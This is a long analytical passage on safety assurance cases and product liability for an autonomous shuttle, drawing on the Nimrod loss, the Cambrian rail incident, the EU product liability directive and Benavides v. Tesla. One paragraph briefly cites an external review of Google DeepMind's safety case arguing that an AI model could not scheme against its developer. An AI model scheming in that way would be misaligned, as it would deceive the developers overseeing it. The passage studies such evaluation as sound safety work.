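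Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for a voluntary system of this kind. The government would authorise and oversee the private bodies, and developers that joined would receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Specialist verifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. Developers would also know their obligations before releasing a model, instead of learning them from a jury years later. AV STEP's failure to attract companies supports part of this argument, because it suggests a voluntary programme needs to offer participants something valuable.

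But that reward also gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one verifier, and each verifier makes mistakes independently. A developer that can try five verifiers and keep only a favourable result has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting legal protection for the model. Verifiers with similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure. But if the developer knows that one verifier is lenient, it needs only one attempt. The people who might be hurt have no say in which verifier the developer chooses.

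Supporters answer that the government could withdraw a careless verifier's licence. This would be a strong deterrent if the verifier's customers also lost their protection, because developers would then want a verifier with a good reputation. It would work less well for rare catastrophes, since a lenient verifier could operate for years before a model it had certified caused serious harm.

Lawmakers could also adopt the limits that EU medical device law places on shopping around for an assessor, especially the duty to disclose earlier refusals. A verifier that knew about the shuttle's first assessment would at least have to consider how the shuttle operates on wet nights.

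A more thorough solution is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

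This is good evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects their honesty. AI verifiers would be harder to check, though, because there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe enough, whereas a second person can measure the smoke from the same chimney.

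## Does the assurance case remain valid after a disagreement?

The shuttle's regulator approved all-weather service even though the assessor still considered the developer's assurance case inadequate for wet nights. Whether that case is still valid depends on what "valid" means. The word could refer to any of four criteria, and a case can meet three of them without meeting the other: the argument is sound, the case conforms to a standard, the regulator accepts it, or it still describes the shuttle in service.

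### Four meanings of "valid"

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, calls for both soundness and "indefeasibility", which means roughly that no new objection would overturn the conclusion. The conclusion of the shuttle's argument follows well enough from its premises. If the test record meets the criterion and the tests resemble the service, the service should meet the criterion too. But the tests included far too little wet-night driving to resemble the service, so the second premise is false and the argument is unsound.

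Conformity is easier to check, so auditors may be tempted to check nothing else. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can go through every document required by a standard without anyone stating why those documents demonstrate safety. This becomes a problem when the assumptions behind the standard no longer hold. Many standards are based on the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple, like a light barrier that shuts down a machine, and don't have to interpret a busy street.

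A good safety argument can also fail to conform to a standard. Adler and Klaes explain that the strictest level in one widely used standard allows a safety function to fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, while classification software trained on data generally makes a mistake once in 10 to 1,000. A shuttle slow enough to stop in time despite such mistakes might be safe and still have no way to meet the standard.

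The regulator's acceptance of an assurance case legally determines what the operator may do, but it does not ensure that the case still matches the system. People easily forget this once they have the approval. Haddon-Cave, a judge who had led an inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, complained in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that safety cases "languish on shelves" and that those for old aircraft described the machine as designed and ignored its age.

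| What fails | How it can fail while the other three hold |
|---|---|
| The argument | Too few wet-night kilometres support the all-weather claim, although the file has every required document, the regulator has approved the service and the software hasn't changed |
| Conformity | The evidence is good and the regulator grants an exemption, but the standard has no rules for software that learned from examples |
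| Acceptance | The case is sound, conforms and is up to date, but the regulator wants a safer shuttle than the acceptance criterion requires |
| Match with the system in use | The case is sound, conforming and approved, but it describes last month's software and the shuttle now runs a new version |

The regulator's decision doesn't make the argument in an assurance case better or worse, because neither approval nor refusal adds evidence about how the bus drives on wet nights. The regulator may have had decent reasons for approving it, such as night workers with no other bus, but those are reasons to accept a risk, not evidence that the risk is low. If the regulator had seen evidence the assessor hadn't, such as camera tests in artificial rain, the developer could add it to the case. That evidence might repair the argument, whether or not the regulator approved the bus.

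Some disagreements are about the top-level claim of the assurance case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which applies the Assurance 2.0 approach to advanced AI, treats whether a case has the right top-level claim as one of the case's uncertainties. If the regulator averages the collision rate over the whole service and the assessor wants the target met in each condition, the same evidence can soundly support one claim but not the other. The developer then needs to state which claim the case supports.

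### What should a developer do with a defeater?

The assessor's finding about wet nights is a defeater, and its type matters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the shuttle fails to brake for a dummy on a dark, wet track. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, such as gaps in the test logs. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from the evidence to the claim, so the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

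The assessor raised an undercutting defeater because kilometres driven in dry conditions are a poor basis for conclusions about wet nights. This challenges the evidence without showing that the shuttle is dangerous in the rain, so the developer could fairly object if a newspaper reported that the assessor had found it dangerous.

Under Assurance 2.0, the developer and its reviewers look for every defeater they can find and work out what would show each one to be true or false. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the team can stop considering a defeater if the evidence refutes it, but must change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains it. The case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. An approved case can therefore be incomplete, as the shuttle's is.

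The developer could try to answer the finding with evidence. Driving about a million kilometres on wet nights would take a long time, so it would probably combine several weaker arguments, such as measurements of what the cameras detect in heavy rain, braking tests on a wet track and a smaller amount of road driving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that combining alternative arguments can raise confidence by reducing the assumptions a case depends on. This works best when the arguments don't share a weakness, as three tests that all use the same rain simulator would.

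The developer could instead narrow the claim to dry weather. Adler and Klaes give a smaller example of narrowing a claim, in which an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat. The safety argument assumes that the camera can detect this heat through whatever the workers are wearing, so the manufacturer might have to limit the system's use by restricting what they wear. Narrowing the claim is usually the quickest honest response, but the developer then can't offer the night service it wanted to sell.

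A third possibility is that the developer changes the system, for example by adding radar, which copes better with rain than cameras do, or by making the shuttle drive more slowly on wet roads. But new equipment can introduce new faults, and some of the old test kilometres may no longer count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes cases gaining claims and evidence as the team deals with defeaters, so a longer case after a disagreement isn't necessarily a bad sign.

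Finally, the developer can record the doubt and ask the people responsible to accept it. Developers can abuse this response more easily than the others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers of a safety-critical system allow a defeater to remain only if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. The paper reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. The company called the defeaters it had listed important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

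They also suggest that reviewers judge the residual risk themselves before reading the developer's opinion, to reduce bias. For the shuttle, a reviewer might accept a doubt about a flood that happens once in thirty years. But wet nights occur every few weeks, and the evidence doesn't rule out a collision rate more than a hundred times the target, so it would be hard to call this doubt residual.

An overruled finding should stay in the file with the reasons for rejecting it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater that includes the rationale, underlying assumptions and potential impact, and describes this information as especially important when someone dismisses a defeater. The rationale should be something a later reviewer could check, or a court if someone sued, so "Track tests in March showed normal braking in heavy rain" would be a better entry than "The regulator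 approved the service". The paper also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A developer could fill its file with weak objections and answer them all, which would make the one that mattered hard to find.

### Which claims survive the rain finding?

A small claim tree shows how far the damage spreads. Suppose 1.1 million of the shuttle's 1.2 million test kilometres were dry.

- **Top claim:** The shuttle is safe enough for public service in all weather, day and night.
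  - **Dry-weather claim:** It is safe enough in dry weather.
    - Evidence: 1.1 million dry test km without an injury collision.
    - Side claim: The dry tests resemble dry service.
  - **Wet-weather claim:** It is safe enough in wet weather.
    - Evidence: 100,000 wet test km without an injury collision, of which 9,000 km were in heavy rain at night.
    - Side claim: The wet tests resemble wet service.
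  - **Side claim for both branches:** The collision detector, which logs impacts during tests, recorded every injury collision.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a side claim gives additional justification or assumptions for an argument. The assessor's finding defeats the side claim that the wet-weather tests resemble service in wet weather, because the tests included so little heavy rain at night. The wet-weather claim then loses its support, and so does the top claim, because it needs both branches.

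The dry-weather claim still holds because nothing in that branch depends on rain. By the same calculation as before, its upper limit is 3/1.1, or about 2.7 injury collisions per million km, which is within the target of 3. The developer could offer a dry-weather service without driving another kilometre. But it couldn't simply add daytime drizzle back, because all 100,000 wet kilometres together give a limit of about 30, ten times the target. Mileage alone therefore doesn't support the rest of the wet-weather claim either.

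Suppose an engineer discovers that the collision detector misses gentle impacts, so the shuttle might have nudged a cyclist off balance without anyone counting it. This is an undermining defeater, and it defeats both branches because both rely on the same count. A single missed injury in dry weather would raise the dry-weather limit to about 4.3. Until the developer checked the test videos or repeated the tests, even a dry-weather service would lack support.

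An assessor and a regulator who disagree can use a tree like this to see how much of the case is in dispute. They might both accept the dry-weather branch, and the regulator could then approve that part while the developer collects more evidence. If they disagree about the detector, there is no uncontested part to approve.

Narrowing the claim also creates new work, because the weather can change while the shuttle is carrying passengers. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) splits the main safety claim into one about operation inside the defined conditions and another about what happens outside them. Version 1.1 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) came out in July.

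Under the 2022 version, the developer must show that the system recognises the boundary of its operating conditions, crosses it safely and can minimise risk outside it. A dry-weather shuttle would have to detect rain early and then, for example, stop at the next shelter or hand over to a human driver. If it stopped in a traffic lane whenever it rained, the service could be dangerous even if the narrower claim were true.

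### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, examined both the fire and the aircraft's safety case. It found that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary.

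BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and then a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. One of them was the fire hazard from the duct. The project team later classed it as "Tolerable", which made an unanswered defeater look like a doubt that someone had properly assessed and accepted.

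An independent adviser should have been able to notice this by reading the reports. According to the inquiry, QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. It had never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The project team failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

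This account describes a failure of review, not an objection that was overruled. An open conflict between the adviser and the project team would have been better.

Many of those involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Long experience is evidence, but only about the aircraft as it was then and how people used it. The manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the first two decades of flights showed little about the most likely source of the fuel. Haddon-Cave later criticised military safety cases for setting out to argue that a system was safe instead of examining why it might not be. One remedy, mentioned in *Assurance 2.0*, is a countercase, an organised argument for the opposite conclusion.

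Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in December that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. Sir Robert Nelson independently reviewed the inquiry's criticisms of QinetiQ, and the company created the post of group safety director in response to his recommendations (GovCon Wire, 2010). The technical comparison with the shuttle is weak because the Nimrod was an ageing aircraft with a crew. The human failings carry over much better, because an assessor can fail to read a report about any machine.

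### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The second history is closer to the shuttle because it involves safety-critical software, although the trains had drivers. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer sends speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab, and the system enforces them automatically. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people using the crossing enough warning. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how this happened.

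The temporary limits were stored in computer memory that is erased by a restart. After a restart the evening before, a second system should have sent them again, but it had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The signallers' screen still showed all the limits as in place.

The designers had known that the second system wasn't reliable enough on its own. The rules required the highest of four safety levels for speed data, and this system was built to the second. Signallers were supposed to compensate by checking the screen after each restart. However, the same software handled both the reloading and the information on the screen, so one fault disabled both the reloading and the check on it. In claim-tree terms, two branches that looked independent relied on the same false side claim.

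The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had based part of its safety argument on a similar system for a high-speed line in France. The assessor raised an observation in its most serious category because it hadn't seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, hadn't required a separate safety case for that product, and instead supplied SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system.

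The assessor accepted this and closed the observation. It could have asked for more justification or reported the gap to the review panel of Network Rail, which owns the line. But the French system wasn't finished, and before it opened, engineers moved its temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. The Welsh system kept the old arrangement, and neither the assessor nor Network Rail knew about the French change.

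RAIB says only that the panel might "possibly" have asked for more if the observation had stayed open, and that caution seems right. Network Rail had reviewed the same documents and missed the same things. It also hadn't asked the assessor to examine the software requirements critically, and the notified body didn't have to look at this system in detail. Each reviewer had a limited task, and none closely examined the part that contained the fault.

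The assessor withdrew its own objection, so this wasn't an open conflict either. A record in the style of *Defeater Cards* might have helped. If the assessor had closed the observation on the written assumption that the French design was final, the later change would have been an obvious reason to reopen it. RAIB now reminds assessors to understand how thorough someone else's review was before relying on it, and to check that a product's earlier use was comparable to the planned one. This advice applies directly to developers of autonomous systems, who often reuse software from one vehicle or city in another.

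RAIB also recommended a permanent technical fix. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, ORR, reported that this recommendation was closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

### When should someone review the case again?

The French redesign was a change that should have prompted a new review. For an autonomous system, the most frequent such change will be a software update. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, note that the car industry's main functional safety standard requires developers to reflect the impact of system changes in the safety case, and that doing this by hand is a burden for teams that change their software often. A claim tree can reduce the work. For example, an update to the shuttle's rain filter should mainly affect the wet-weather branch, although someone still has to check that the filter does nothing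 on dry days.

An assurance case may also stop being valid when operating conditions change. Sivakumar and colleagues cite the principle that someone must assure a system's safety again when its operational context changes. The operator may notice such a change before the developer does. If the operator extended the shuttle's route past a primary school, the same vehicle would encounter more children. In a similar example, Hawkins and colleagues advise the developer of a shuttle bus for pedestrianised areas to treat children and adults as separate elements of the operating conditions. A case that mentions only "people" would wrongly appear to cover the route past the school.

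Incidents should trigger a review even when nobody gets hurt. In November 2004, the same kind of duct that probably started the Nimrod fire ruptured on another Nimrod, and the inquiry called this a missed "wake up call". A review also needs data. On the Cambrian line, staff trying to restore the train service deleted the database and overwrote some of the logs, so RAIB could never confirm the original fault. The shuttle's operator needs instructions to copy the logs before restarting anything.

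Safety indicators can give a warning before an incident. The Cambrian system was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year, and software failures that affected trains were more than three times as frequent as the reliability target allowed. Most of these failures were harmless in themselves. But each restart made safety depend on the signallers' check, and reviewers investigating why the restarts were so frequent might also have examined how good the check was.

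*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using such indicators to update confidence in a claim while the system is running. The formula from Herd and colleagues, which gave a belief of 0.8 for eight favourable items of evidence, shows how this could work. If two indicators then give unfavourable results, belief falls to 8/12, or 0.67, disbelief rises from 0 to 0.17, and uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.17. The developer has a little more evidence than before but less reason to be confident. If it had decided in advance to review the case whenever belief fell below 0.7, it couldn't explain away the bad results afterwards.

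The York method covers only the period before a system enters service, so the developer and operator need a separate arrangement for all of this. They should watch an overruled finding more closely than the rest of the case. If wet nights make up 5% of the shuttle's service, it would have to drive about 20 million km to cover the million wet-night km that would prove the regulator right. If the true rate on wet nights were 30 injury collisions per million km, the first injury would come, on average, after less than 700,000 km of service. They would do better to count how often the shuttle brakes late for a pedestrian in the rain, and to suspend the night service if that happens more often than on dry nights.

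## Does approval protect the developer if an assessor had objected?

The regulator's approval will usually help the developer in court, but it rarely defeats the injured pedestrian's claim by itself. The assessor's overruled objection is most useful to the pedestrian as evidence that the developer knew about a possible danger and kept the service running.

### What does each combination tend to prove?

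A court may have to consider both whether the shuttle was defective and whether the company took reasonable care. A careful company can still sell a defective product, so the answers may differ. In the United States, a jury may also award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. The company's knowledge of the risk matters a great deal in that decision. European courts rarely award punitive damages in cases like this one.

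| Assessor | Regulator | Defect | Reasonable care | Knowledge of the risk | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | Evidence against a defect, though both may have missed it | Strong evidence of care | Little, unless the developer knew something it hadn't told them | Unlikely, unless the developer misled them |
| Against | For | Mixed; the approval counts for more if the regulator examined the same risk | Depends on how the developer answered the objection | Strong evidence that the developer knew of the doubt from the date of the report | Possible if the developer ignored a serious warning |
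| For | Against | Some evidence of a defect if the refusal was about danger, little if it was about paperwork | The report helps, but running the system without permission would usually outweigh it | The developer knew the regulator's reasons | A serious possibility if the developer went ahead anyway |
| Against | Against | Strong evidence if both identified the danger that caused the harm | Very hard to show if the developer went ahead | Strongest | Most likely |

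The facts of a case can easily reverse these tendencies. An approval based on brake tests is weak evidence about how well cameras work in the rain, and an objection about rain is irrelevant to a crash in dry weather.

### The shuttle's developer and operator

The shuttle belongs in the table's second row. It hit the pedestrian in just the conditions that worried the assessor, but the pedestrian still has to connect the objection to the collision. The objection becomes important evidence if the logs show that the cameras missed the pedestrian in the rain, but it hardly matters if a brake pipe burst.

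The developer could fairly point out that the assessor found the evidence inadequate but did not find the shuttle dangerous. So the developer knew that nobody had established how safe the shuttle was on wet nights. That is less damning than knowing that people would get hurt, but it is still a reason to act.

Whether the developer took reasonable care depends largely on what it did after reading the report. It would have a good defence if it had sent the regulator the whole report, tested the cameras in artificial rain and slowed the shuttle on wet roads. If it had left the report out of its application, the approval would be a poor answer to the assessor's objection, because the regulator would not have considered that objection.

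American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. Suppose the shuttles drive 50,000 km a year on wet nights, an average injury collision causes $100,000 of harm, and a staffed bus on those nights would cost an extra $60,000 a year. If the shuttles just meet the target of 3 injury collisions per million km, they cause 0.15 collisions a year, or $15,000 of harm. At 30 per million km, they cause 1.5 collisions a year, or $150,000 of harm. Let *q* be the probability of the higher rate. The staffed bus is worth its cost if 15,000 × (1 − *q*) + 150,000 × *q* is more than 60,000, which is true when *q* is above one third.

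This simplified example assumes that the staffed bus never hurts anyone and that only two rates are possible, but it shows how an objection about missing evidence can affect the developer's duty. A developer that has read the report has to ask how likely the higher rate is, and it can't defend itself well if it never tried to find out.

The operator's position depends on whether it saw the assessor's report. Approval allows the operator to run the shuttle on wet nights but doesn't require it to, so an operator that knew about the objection could have used ordinary buses until better evidence arrived. If the operator never saw the report, it has a much better defence, at least until its own drivers or passengers start reporting near misses, and the developer would have to explain why it withheld the report.

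To win punitive damages, the pedestrian would need more than the assessor's report. An open disagreement, with reasons on both sides and a regulator that had read them, looks like an honest difference of opinion. Emails showing that managers expected injuries and launched anyway to meet a sales deadline would be much stronger evidence.

### When can federal law block a claim in the United States?

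Injured people in the United States usually sue under state law. Federal law can override, or "preempt", such a claim, and the court then dismisses it however dangerous the product was. In several Supreme Court cases, whether federal law preempted the claim has depended on what the regulator did and what Congress wrote.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) gave manufacturers the most protection. A balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device through its most demanding procedure, spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. The Court held that a jury would impose such a requirement by finding the design unsafe, so the patient's claims failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal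 requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

Under a similar law for shuttles, the assessor's objection might not help the pedestrian much. The Court had already ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that people can't bring state claims for fraud on the FDA, so the pedestrian's case might fail even if the developer had hidden the report from the regulator.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Court ruled against the manufacturer. Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court held that the manufacturer remained responsible for its warnings and could have strengthened them without waiting for permission. Congress hadn't included a clause for prescription drugs like the one for medical devices. The result might have been different if the manufacturer had clearly shown that the FDA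 would have rejected a stronger warning.

Under the "saving clause" in federal vehicle safety law, complying with a federal safety standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. This favours injured people, but the clause has limits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems while it phased in the new technology. The Supreme Court held that requiring airbags in every car would frustrate that plan, so it blocked her claim despite the saving clause.

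In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the regulator had also given manufacturers a choice, between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. The Court let the family of a woman killed while wearing a lap belt sue, because preserving that choice wasn't a significant aim of the rule. The regulator had allowed either belt mainly because it doubted that the better one was worth its cost.

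A regulator's decision to do nothing usually gives a manufacturer even less protection. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards on boat propellers and decided against it. The Court still allowed a claim that a boat engine should have had one.

If the shuttle ran in an American city, its developer would therefore struggle to block the pedestrian's claim. NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, doesn't approve vehicles the way the FDA approves high-risk medical devices, and its standards barely cover driving skill. The developer would need to identify a federal policy that an award to the pedestrian would frustrate. Otherwise, its compliance with federal standards would be evidence for the jury to weigh.

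### The EU's new product liability rules

Member states must write Directive (EU) 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software update may bring an older shuttle under the new rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product.

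Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the relevant safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by a public authority or by a company in the supply chain. If the regulator suspended the shuttle's night service after the collision, the pedestrian could use the suspension as evidence, but it wouldn't create a presumption of defect by itself. A court could also consider an assessor's private objection as one of the circumstances, even though it isn't an official intervention.

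The pedestrian first has to obtain the report. Article 9 lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the pedestrian has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. If the developer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the shuttle was defective.

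The court also presumes a defect if the shuttle broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that the pedestrian would face excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the injury, even after disclosure, the court presumes the unproven element once the pedestrian shows it is likely. The assessor's report could help show that likelihood, but its finding that evidence was missing wouldn't be enough without evidence from the collision itself, such as camera images. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

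The developer can't escape liability merely by showing that the regulator approved the shuttle. Article 11 provides a defence only if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. Suppose the law required a particular headlight that dazzled the shuttle's own cameras in heavy rain. The developer could use the defence, because obeying the law left it no safe alternative. But the approval only permitted wet-night service, so the developer could have kept the shuttle in the depot.

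A developer may also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can limit this defence. The assessor's objection would make the defence harder to use, because the assessor had already identified where to look for the defect.

The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A claim against a company as operator of the service would usually depend on national traffic or negligence law.

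### How do British courts treat approval?

British courts also treat approval as evidence. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip had fractured inside a patient. The judge accepted that regulatory approval and compliance with standards could carry considerable weight in deciding what level of safety people were entitled to expect, but neither was a complete defence. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), brought by more than 300 people with metal-on-metal hips, the court took a similar approach, with the weight depending on the facts. DePuy, the manufacturer, won both cases.

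The comparison with the shuttle is fairly good here because the courts were applying a general product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The shuttle's approval should count for a lot if the regulator had read the assessor's report and examined the wet-night evidence itself, but for much less if it had looked only at the average collision rate. The Act's defence for defects that result from obeying the law is about as narrow as the EU's.

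The pedestrian might not need to prove a defect. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first. The victim must still show that the vehicle caused the accident, and the insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. This applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving under the legislation.

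The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the developer. The dispute about the assessor's report would be part of that second claim, between companies that can afford expert witnesses, and the pedestrian wouldn't have to wait for it to end.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows how a court handled warnings about a vehicle that the regulator had allowed on the road. The vehicle is only partly comparable to the shuttle, because it had a human driver and no appointed assessor.

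The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver assistance system, switched on. He overrode the system's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't warn McGee about them or apply the emergency brakes.

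Much of the case was about operating conditions. Tesla told owners in the manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked it there and done more to keep drivers attentive. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by stopping, shifting into Park and setting off again.

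In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that a driver who presses the accelerator is telling the car to go. It also argued that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance restricted the roads on which the assistance worked, and that this model had a different, hands-free system.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

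The jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award punitive damages, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The firm adds that a fully autonomous truck would have no human driver to take two-thirds of the blame. The same is true of the shuttle, although its developer and operator might blame each other.

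Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Stempel, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed a brief from business groups supporting the company. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

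One issue is whether the $200 million punitive award exceeds Florida's cap, which is normally three times compensatory damages. Tesla calculates the cap from its own share of the compensatory damages, which gives about $128 million. Using the victims' full losses would give $387 million. The award fits under the cap only if the calculation starts from a figure well above Tesla's share.

### How did the court use the NTSB's warning?

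The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, but it can't approve or ban a car. Tesla hadn't appointed it as an assessor to judge a safety case, but it had independently warned Tesla about a similar problem.

After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla, one of the six, didn't respond.

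Tesla contends that NHTSA, the regulator, rejected those recommendations, citing a June 2020 letter. The judge recorded this argument without deciding whether it was right. The letter came 14 months after the Key Largo crash, so Tesla can't have relied on it before the crash. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla began a recall in December 2023. On driver attention, at least, the regulator ended up close to the investigator's view.

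In June 2025, before the trial, the judge had to decide whether the jury could consider punitive damages. She concluded that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life, citing the NTSB's recommendation, Tesla's public statements and evidence that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.

The jury wasn't allowed to see the recommendation, however, because federal law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), issued the day before the trial, allowed factual reports by individual NTSB investigators but excluded the Board's findings. The judge explained that the law didn't apply to NHTSA's reports, but she excluded one covering 211 frontal crashes because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the crashes were similar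 enough.

The judge partly changed her mind six days into the trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) allowed the jury to hear about the crashes in NHTSA's report that had happened before the Key Largo crash, but only as evidence that Tesla was on notice of a possible defect. Tesla and NHTSA had since identified the same problem with driver attention across Tesla's models, which persuaded the judge that the crashes were similar enough for this purpose. The regulator's later conclusions thus helped the plaintiffs show what Tesla could have known earlier.

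None of this shows why the jury decided as it did. Jurors also heard about three other crashes, Tesla's handling of the crash data and statements by Elon Musk, and they didn't have to explain their reasoning. The court kept the NTSB's conclusions from them, so we can't attribute the verdict to the Board's warning.

The shuttle's developer might be worse off than Tesla in this respect, because the federal law covers the NTSB but not private assessors. An American court could let a jury see the shuttle assessor's report to show that the assessor had warned the developer, even if other evidence rules prevented the pedestrian from using it to prove that the warning was correct.

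### Should meeting a private standard protect the developer?

In *Swords and Shields* (2025), law professor Marchant proposes giving private safety standards more weight in lawsuits about autonomous vehicles. A company that met the standards could use this as evidence that its design was sound and that it had been careful. This partial "shield" would be strongest against punitive damages. If the company failed to meet the standards, the injured person could use the failure as a partial "sword" to argue the opposite.

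This builds on the existing practice of most American courts, which admit private standards as evidence in negligence and product liability cases without treating them as decisive. Pennsylvania is an exception. Its highest court has held that a manufacturer can't use industry standards as a defence in strict liability cases, which are about the product rather than how careful the company was.

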